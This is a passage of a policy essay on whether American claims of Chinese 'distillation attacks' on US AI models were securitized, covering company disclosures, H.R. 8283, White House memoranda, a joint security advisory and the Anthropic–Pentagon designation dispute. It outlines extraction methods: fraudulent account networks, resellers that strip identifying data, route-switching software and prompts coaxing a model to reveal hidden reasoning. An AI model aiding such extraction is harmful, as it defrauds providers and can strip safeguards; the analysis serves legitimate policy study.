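The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits the reported conduct better. Breaking a provider's terms is not generally enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether users had entered a part of a system that was closed to them, not whether they had a bad purpose. But someone who returns under a false name after the provider has cut them off is getting around a barrier, which Sokhansanj considers a more promising basis for a case. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise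 holds that the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher model. The drawback for the companies is that such a case punishes the deception and not the distillation, so a rival that used honest accounts would face little legal risk from it.

Any of these claims would be hard to enforce against a developer in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* makes this point about criminal indictments, and a civil judgment would be worth little unless the developer had assets that an American court could reach. The article concludes that the government should lead with its national security powers. Henderson and Lemley's work suggests caution, because Congress deliberately limited copyright to keep some things free for everyone to use. If the law leaves model outputs unprotected for that reason, a company that gets them protected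 through security policy has avoided an argument about competition that it might have lost.

### How the complaint changed

The public dispute began in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among the first to speak, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reports that OpenAI issued a statement in response. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were already investigating, so Sacks may have been repeating OpenAI's suspicions.

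Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported that OpenAI was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". The wording was mild, and the press described the offence as a breach of OpenAI's terms of service. In the same statement, quoted by Semafor, OpenAI referred to groups in China trying to replicate "advanced U.S. AI models" and promised to keep working closely with the US government. The complaint was more than commercial because it named a foreign adversary, though OpenAI had not yet described any harm beyond the copying.

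Two months later, in its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI described a contest between political systems and said that AI built on democratic principles had to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation, so the committee needed little persuading when OpenAI wrote to it the following year.

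In September 2025, Anthropic wrote a security restriction into its terms, barring companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude wherever they operated. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) says the ban widened existing restrictions on countries that Anthropic considers authoritarian. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, was that such customers could build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this was the first time a major American AI company had publicly excluded customers because of who owned them.

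After this change, a Chinese developer that used Claude broke a security rule as well as a commercial one, even if it never trained a model on Claude's answers. The change may also have strengthened Anthropic's legal position. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to enforce terms that prevent harmful uses than terms that prevent competition, unless the safety purpose is a pretext for a commercial one. A court would have to decide which kind the ownership ban is.

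### Three disclosures in February 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on 12 February 2026, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, which carries Bloomberg's coverage of the memo, reports that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid their origin. OpenAI also said that copied models often lose their safeguards, which could allow misuse in biology or chemistry, and that DeepSeek's chatbot censored topics such as Taiwan.

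OpenAI asked for modest measures. *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes its request that the government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". OpenAI's readers went further. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said the Chinese Communist Party's method was to "steal, copy, and kill". The next day, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented the affair as part of a pattern of theft meant to strengthen the Chinese military.

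Google published its own report on the same day as OpenAI's memo and treated very similar conduct as a business problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls distillation without permission "a method of intellectual property theft" and attributes it to private companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, someone tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. It said the danger fell mainly on companies that build and sell models, not on ordinary users, and mentioned takedowns and legal action as possible responses. However, the same report also covers spying by Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers, so readers see commercial copying presented alongside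 threats from hostile states.

Anthropic's disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), followed on 23 February. It traced the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and gave grounds for naming each of the three developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Specific grounds for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Details of the requests led to particular researchers |
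| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of software tools | Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Technical traces, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, few enough that one account might not stand out. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one ability. Resellers ran many of the accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own systems.

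Anthropic's evidence is specific, and Toner called the overall evidence of Chinese distillation strong. But outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's evidence, because the company published its conclusions and one approximate prompt, not its records. Some details also have innocent explanations. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller would do that, but so would any heavy user who wanted the better model. DeepSeek's share was so small that Sokhansanj thinks it may have been ordinary practice for AI companies.

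### From broken terms to chip controls

In its disclosure, Anthropic first says that the developers violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and within a few paragraphs it moves on to weapons, surveillance and export controls. It says that the threat "extends beyond any single company or region" and that "the window to act is narrow". To support this urgency, it says the campaigns are becoming more intense and sophisticated, but it does not explain what will happen when the window closes.

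Anthropic's security claim depends on copied models losing their safeguards. It writes that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later says only that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The weaker claim is easier to defend because research on distillation and safety is mixed. Anthropic then warns of bioweapons and cyberattacks, of foreign developers who "can" pass unprotected capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies, and of open-weight releases that no government can control. Almost all of its evidence concerns the first step in this argument, the collection of Claude's answers. The later steps are possibilities, and Anthropic gives no example of a copied capability in a Chinese weapon or surveillance system.

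What Anthropic says needs protection changes over the course of its argument. At first it is Anthropic's service, then US national security, then everyone who might suffer from an unprotected model, and finally "America's lead in AI". In Corry's terms, a model without safeguards is a risk, while a rival closing in on the American lead is a threat. Anthropic doesn't separate the two, so a reader worried about bioweapons may end up supporting chip controls.

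This is not quite a securitizing move by Wæver's original standard, because Anthropic never says that the survival of the United States is at stake. It comes close, because Anthropic describes a hostile power, says the time to act is shrinking, and calls for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry, policymakers and the AI community worldwide. Floyd would call it a securitizing request. Anthropic mostly asks for coordination. The only extraordinary measure it supports is export controls, which were already in force.

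Anthropic argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The second point is partly right, because a distiller still needs its own chips for reinforcement learning. But distillation also lets it use the provider's computing power, and blocking its accounts would address that more directly than blocking chips.

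The first point makes the controls hard to judge, because if Chinese developers catch up, their success can be attributed to copying, while falling behind still counts as evidence that the controls work. Only a measurement of how much distillation contributes to their progress could resolve this, and none is public.

### A warning or a request for protection?

There is a good case that the companies reported a real danger. Nobody else can observe the traffic on their systems, and three competitors reported similar conduct within two weeks. Anthropic had also acted on its position before it made the accusation, with the September ban that put hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at risk, according to TRT World. Just Security argues that the companies cannot solve the problem alone, because resellers replace a closed account within hours and a distiller gains a great deal at almost no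 cost. It also cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts make the last step in Anthropic's argument plausible but do not prove it.

Scholars at Fudan University take the opposite view in *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They call the American position "pan-securitization" and say that companies which spend billions of dollars on training want their government to protect them from rivals who can reach similar results cheaply. Fudan is a Chinese state university, and the article treats the success of Chinese companies as proof that the accusations are empty, though that success doesn't disprove them. But the American companies do have a commercial motive. NDTV notes that many Chinese models carry no subscription fee, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover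 enormous investments from paying customers.

The way American companies treat each other also supports the Fudan scholars' argument. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the ban on training competing models had largely gone unenforced, and that he knew of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese ones. The companies tolerated distillation for years and called it a national security matter when Chinese competitors did it on a large scale. Critics add that the companies trained their own models on other people's work. If distillation will benefit the Chinese military, that is a reason to treat DeepSeek differently from xAI, but this claim has the least evidence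 of any part of the security argument.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosure also suggests a link to the debate over export controls. At the end of 2025 President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and in January his administration replaced a presumption against such exports with case-by-case review. Weeks later, Anthropic published its disclosure and presented distillation as a further reason for controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* noted the connection at the time. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for technological sanctions on China a year earlier, so the company had probably found new support for a policy it already wanted.

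The two accounts are compatible, and each explains a different part of what the companies said. The companies are most credible about what they saw on their own systems, such as false accounts, resellers and repetitive prompts, and least credible about export controls, where they have the most to gain and know no more than anyone else. If protection had been their only aim, they would probably have asked for more. OpenAI wanted shared defences, Google relied on its terms and its engineers, and none of the three disclosures included a call for sanctions on the accused companies.

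### Is "distillation attack" the right name?

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that some Chinese developers abuse access to American companies' models and that the companies should stop them. But he objects to calling this a "distillation attack", because the phrase associates the wrongdoing with a technique that almost everyone uses. The Olmo models that he helps to build learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. It is also often unclear whether a model counts as distilled. A developer might use GPT to train a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, then train a new model on a large collection of documents prepared with that program. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. He would rather call the Chinese developers' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", and he fears that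 lawmakers who don't know the difference will make Chinese open-weight models legally risky for the American academics and small companies that depend on them.

The best reply is that security researchers use "attack" without implying war or even crime. They have studied the copying of models through repeated queries since at least 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, long before anyone accused DeepSeek of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "model extraction attack" in this tradition. Lambert's alternative, "jailbreaking", is also too narrow because it describes attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported no such attempts by MiniMax, which ran by far the largest campaign and apparently collected ordinary answers about code. That campaign was abusive because of its false accounts, scale and purpose.

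The reply works for engineers but not for members of Congress, who hear "attack" beside "authoritarian governments" and do not think of it as a research term. The technical term has also broadened. The 2016 researchers reconstructed models from their answers, whereas distilling a modern language model cannot reproduce the whole model. Google's definition covers an adversary who uses legitimate access to gather information for training another model, even without false accounts or broken barriers. Read literally, it could cover a university group that paid for its account and trained a small model on Gemini's answers without permission. Google does list researchers among those whose extraction attempts it disrupted.

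## Did Washington accept the claim, and what did it do?

Between April and September 2026, a House committee, the White House, the Treasury Secretary and three security agencies described Chinese distillation as theft or a threat to the United States. In early December, there was still no public sign that Washington had sanctioned any company for it.

### Congress calls it theft

On 16 April, the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). Only one of its eight findings is about distillation. The others deal with chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and weak enforcement. The committee put the distillation finding under the heading "What China Must Steal", but admitted that it meant "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct.

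Much of the evidence came from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The committee itself studied the resellers that give Chinese users access to American models. One of them, CloseAI, counts Alibaba, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities among its customers and advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the American companies' private records. But it measures the market for forbidden access rather than distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so many of the resellers' customers may want to use the models, not distill them.

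The committee then went further than its evidence. It concluded that bodies answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and answer, because the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Such traffic is normally encrypted, so a network operator would see much less, although the resellers could read it and Chinese law could oblige them to hand it over. The committee also called the conduct "strategically directed" but cited no order from any Chinese authority.

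It recommended treating distillation as industrial espionage because, it said, the Chinese labs "are not merely violating platform terms of service". It also recommended that the Commerce Department consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List and that the Justice Department review suitable cases for prosecution. These recommendations were not binding. At a hearing on the same day, covered by Asia Times, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have all verified that this is happening". Those three companies made the accusation, so their agreement does not verify it.

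### A bill that would enforce the terms of service

The day before the hearing, Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The person must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's outputs.

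Any one of the three is enough, so a foreign developer with an honest, paid account could commit a "model extraction attack" just by breaking the terms. The American company that sells the model writes those terms and can change them, so the bill would in effect let a private company decide what counts as an offence against national security. The bill applies only to foreigners, but in any country, because its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A laboratory in Paris could therefore face sanctions for conduct that an American rival such as xAI could not be sanctioned for under the bill.

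Most of the bill orders officials to investigate. The State Department would have 180 days to determine who has carried out these attacks, who sold the attackers access and whether any government helped. It would also have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The Commerce Department would report to Congress and set up a confidential channel through which companies could share what they know.

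The penalties are less certain. An interagency committee would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but it could vote no. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger it. The president could also freeze the attackers' property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents block transactions with foreigners. This power would cover the earlier campaigns, but the bill would not require the president to use it.

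The bill declares extraction attacks a threat to national security without offering evidence, and then orders an investigation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues convincingly that the investigation is worthwhile. Sanctions usually rest on files that the public never sees, whereas the investigation could show the public how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation, which nobody has yet established. It could also show that some labs depend on it very little, in which case Congress would have declared the threat too soon.

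The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on 22 April. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, gives the vote as 43 to 0. Unanimity alone proves little, because few bills on China or AI divide the parties, and members could have supported this one for different reasons, including concern only about prices. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed it as a way to stop China getting around chip controls. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reports that Bloomberg presented it as a response to the companies' worry that less safe copies would take their customers and undercut their prices.

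### What the White House memorandum commits to

The day after the committee vote, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) to the heads of government departments. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He attributed these claims to government information that he did not describe, and Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named no company.

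NSTM-4 describes the consequences more carefully than most of the speeches that followed it. It calls legitimate distillation vital and acknowledges that models built through these campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to Kratsios, their advantage is that they appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That is a serious problem for a company trying to sell the original, but a weaker basis for a claim about national security, because a military gains little from a model that scores well on benchmarks but doesn't work well in practice.

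The safety argument also changed. Anthropic had warned that copied models were unlikely to keep safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" and undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". His first claim is stronger than Anthropic's because he alleges intent. His second claim is about political bias, a domestic concern of the Trump administration that none of the companies had raised as a reason to stop distillation.

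Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would tell American companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The first three are ordinary assistance to an industry, and the fourth commits the government only to exploring options. Lawfare called the plan "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese labs.

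Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month, hoping for economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought he might not want to upset Xi Jinping before the visit. The State Department was less reserved in private. Just Security writes that on 24 April the department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named, and sent Beijing a formal message. The instructions brought the claim to a new audience, but such warnings are ordinary diplomacy.

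In June the president went further, in a memorandum mostly about military and intelligence uses of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share intelligence, help vet employees, and give the companies technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. The memorandum imposes no penalty on any Chinese developer.

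### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Officials became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said came close to the best American ones. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. In the technical sense, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider puts in its model's output. Traces of one in a Chinese model would suggest that American output had entered its training data, though perhaps only through the public web.

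The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's recently released model, to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Kratsios again defended legitimate distillation. He also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers, either newly acquired or through Thailand. Chip controls are an established basis for punishing a company, so if Washington does sanction Moonshot, distillation may not be the reason.

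### What three security agencies allege

On 8 September the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reports the total as billions of tokens across millions of interactions. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models each company allegedly targeted and describes how it disguised its requests. Some requests went through cloud providers or resellers that removed identifying data, and the software switched routes when a provider blocked one. Other prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, in order to recover its hidden reasoning trace.

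The advisory is much more detailed than NSTM-4, and the agencies may well have their own intelligence. They named companies that the February disclosures had not, and listed xAI's Grok model among the targets. They also made a judgement about the Chinese government that the American companies were poorly placed to make. But the press accounts describe no records that would let an outsider check the attributions, and the advisory's total is consistent with what the companies had already reported. Anthropic alone had counted 16 million exchanges in February and later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million. The advisory could therefore be a second source for the claim, or largely a government compilation of the companies' own findings.

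The agencies' boldest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The volume of distilled data alone does not support this, since billions of tokens are far too few to replace pretraining. The agencies also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it acquired through distillation. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000, less than 3% of that figure. The omission matters only if one counts what American companies spent developing the abilities, rather than what DeepSeek paid for the answers.

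The agencies were more cautious than Congress about the Chinese government's role. Five months earlier, the Select Committee had called the conduct "strategically directed". The three agencies, which have access to intelligence, did not repeat that. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", so they claimed only that the government knew, and qualified even that with "likely".

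Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes the agencies making both the old commercial complaint, that the companies violate "terms of use", and the security claim, that the extraction is "threatening U.S. technological leadership". The advisory recommends, but does not require, that developers improve detection, share intelligence with one another and alter their responses to suspected distillers.

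The last recommendation could harm innocent customers. As The Next Web describes it, a provider would subtly change its answers to a suspected customer without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A customer suspected by mistake would then be paying for deliberately worse answers, with no way of knowing it.

### Objections in Washington

Some people who accept that Chinese labs behaved badly do not want the government to punish distillation. Fedasiuk argues that Washington should be ready to sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself, which every AI lab uses. He doubts that a ban could be enforced, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. Even if a ban worked, he thinks it would protect two or three frontier companies and harm every other developer. He also warns that ending the Chinese labs' distillation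 campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

Officials mostly draw the same distinction in their speeches, but H.R. 8283 does not. As introduced, the bill covers a breach of terms even without deception. Without that clause, the bill would be close to Fedasiuk's position and would still cover the false accounts and disguised routes in the advisory. The main drawback is that a Chinese developer could distil a model through an account in its own name, at least until the provider closed the account. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping ordinary contract disputes out of sanctions law.

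According to Just Security, industry groups have warned about the cost to cloud companies of complying with the bill. If Commerce put a Chinese lab on the Entity List, American cloud providers and resellers would have to screen their customers for links to the lab and its affiliates. Blocking sanctions would go further, affecting payments, hosting and licences, including for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security still favours using these powers, but with general licences and time for companies to wind down existing business.

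The third difficulty is that antitrust law discourages the information sharing OpenAI had asked for. American developers could detect distillers sooner if they told one another about fraudulent accounts and new tactics, but competitors who exchange information about customers risk an antitrust suit. The developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the law kept this to a minimum.

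A Just Security article predicts that narrow sharing would survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back anyway. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance modelled on their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote that position into law the following year. In NSTM-4, the White House promises to help companies coordinate, but a memorandum cannot change antitrust law. Any guidance would also need a clear limit, because telling a rival what a fake account looks like is different from agreeing with it on which customers to refuse.

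### Has anyone been punished for distillation?

The closest case to action is the proposed addition of DeepSeek to the Entity List. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of a Reuters report, dates the approval to the previous year, so it was not a response to the 2026 disclosures. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, the ground was DeepSeek's help to the Chinese military and intelligence services.

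Washington has acted against Alibaba, but for other reasons. In June the Pentagon designated it a Chinese military company (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). In November the Commerce Department put one of its Singapore subsidiaries on the Entity List, along with six other companies (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*). The department said its concern was the diversion of advanced chips (Telecompaper, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*).

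| Company | Allegation in the September advisory | Known US measure by early December 2026 | Reason for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Entity List entry approved in 2025 but held back | Help to China's military and intelligence services |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | None known | – |
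| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | On the Pentagon's list; Singapore subsidiary on the Entity List | Alleged military status; chip diversion |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning traces and reinforcement learning data | None known | – |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | None known | – |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | On the Entity List since January 2025 | Listed before the public dispute over distillation |

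The House has not passed H.R. 8283 as a separate bill. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but it is unclear whether either version includes the bill.

In October, two members of the House, one from each party, proposed a much milder bill. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on, although three security agencies had already accused six companies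 of "malicious" distillation.

### Accepted as a threat, but not treated as one

Washington has accepted the claim in words. The unanimous committee vote, the White House memorandum and the advisory all treat distillation as a matter of national security, and lawmakers and officials adopted that language freely. They are vaguer about what is in danger, citing American innovation, intellectual property, competitiveness and technological leadership without claiming that the country's survival depends on stopping distillation. CNAS comes closer, arguing that each distilled model locks in gains for China just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. That would make even a small transfer important, but the argument depends on a forecast about AI research as well as on the evidence of copying.

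Most of Washington's actions have been ordinary. Any government might share information with an industry, write best practices or complain to a foreign government. But the partnerships with intelligence agencies and the September advisory are exceptional by Floyd's standard, which counts any use of the security apparatus on a new kind of problem. The NSA is now helping private companies enforce their terms of use, a change that officials justified by the threat of distillation. Participation remains voluntary for the companies, and the help imposes no direct penalty on the Chinese labs.

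Washington has not taken the stronger measures, although Fedasiuk and Just Security both argue that it could do so under existing law. In DeepSeek's case, it reportedly held off because of relations with Beijing. For Wæver, an existential threat must come before every other question, but the administration weighed this one against trade and diplomacy and decided it could wait, as governments do with ordinary policy problems.

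Just Security defends the delay in principle, because a president who is allowed but not required to impose sanctions can bargain with the threat of them. That is possible, but the threat doesn't seem to have worked so far. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot, the company distilled one of Anthropic's newest models despite Washington's warnings since April.

Floyd distinguishes between an issue that is securitized and a securitization that is "successful". Distillation has reached the first stage and only begun to reach the second. Enacting H.R. 8283 could bring it fully to the second, even if the law led to no sanctions, because Floyd counts a new law against the threat as an exceptional measure.

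## Can an American company be declared a security risk over its terms of use?

On 24 February 2026, the day after Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a national security risk. Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. This dispute was also about Claude's terms of use, but here the customer was the US military. Hegseth carried out the threat a week later under two laws. A federal court in California has since struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

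### Two limits in a defence contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

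In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap.

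The Department held that the armed forces, not their suppliers, decide how to use what they buy. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the disagreement was mainly over who had the authority to set them.

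At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and the second that the military could not do without it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

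The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the company was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the memorandum justifying the designation.

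### What the designation does in law

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Department exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Before using either law, Hegseth had to find in writing that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
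| Origin | Congress's response in 2010 to the danger of attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
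| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required, but the Secretary must notify Congress | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote section 3252 because a global technology industry had left the military open to sabotage through the products it bought. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Anthropic was the first American company to be publicly designated a security risk. The 2018 law is worded more broadly, but Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's discussions show it had different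 threats in mind.

Trump and Hegseth also announced more than these laws allow. Section 3252 gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over a contractor's dealings with Anthropic that are unrelated to military systems. The exclusions in the 2018 law likewise concern work for the agency.

### Could Anthropic disrupt a military operation?

The government's best argument is that armed forces cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw or alter during a battle. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified the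 operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

Michael later added that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the Department would have to call it in real time for permission for any exception to either limit. If his account is right, this is the most persuasive part of the government's case, because troops in an emergency may not be able to wait for a company's answer.

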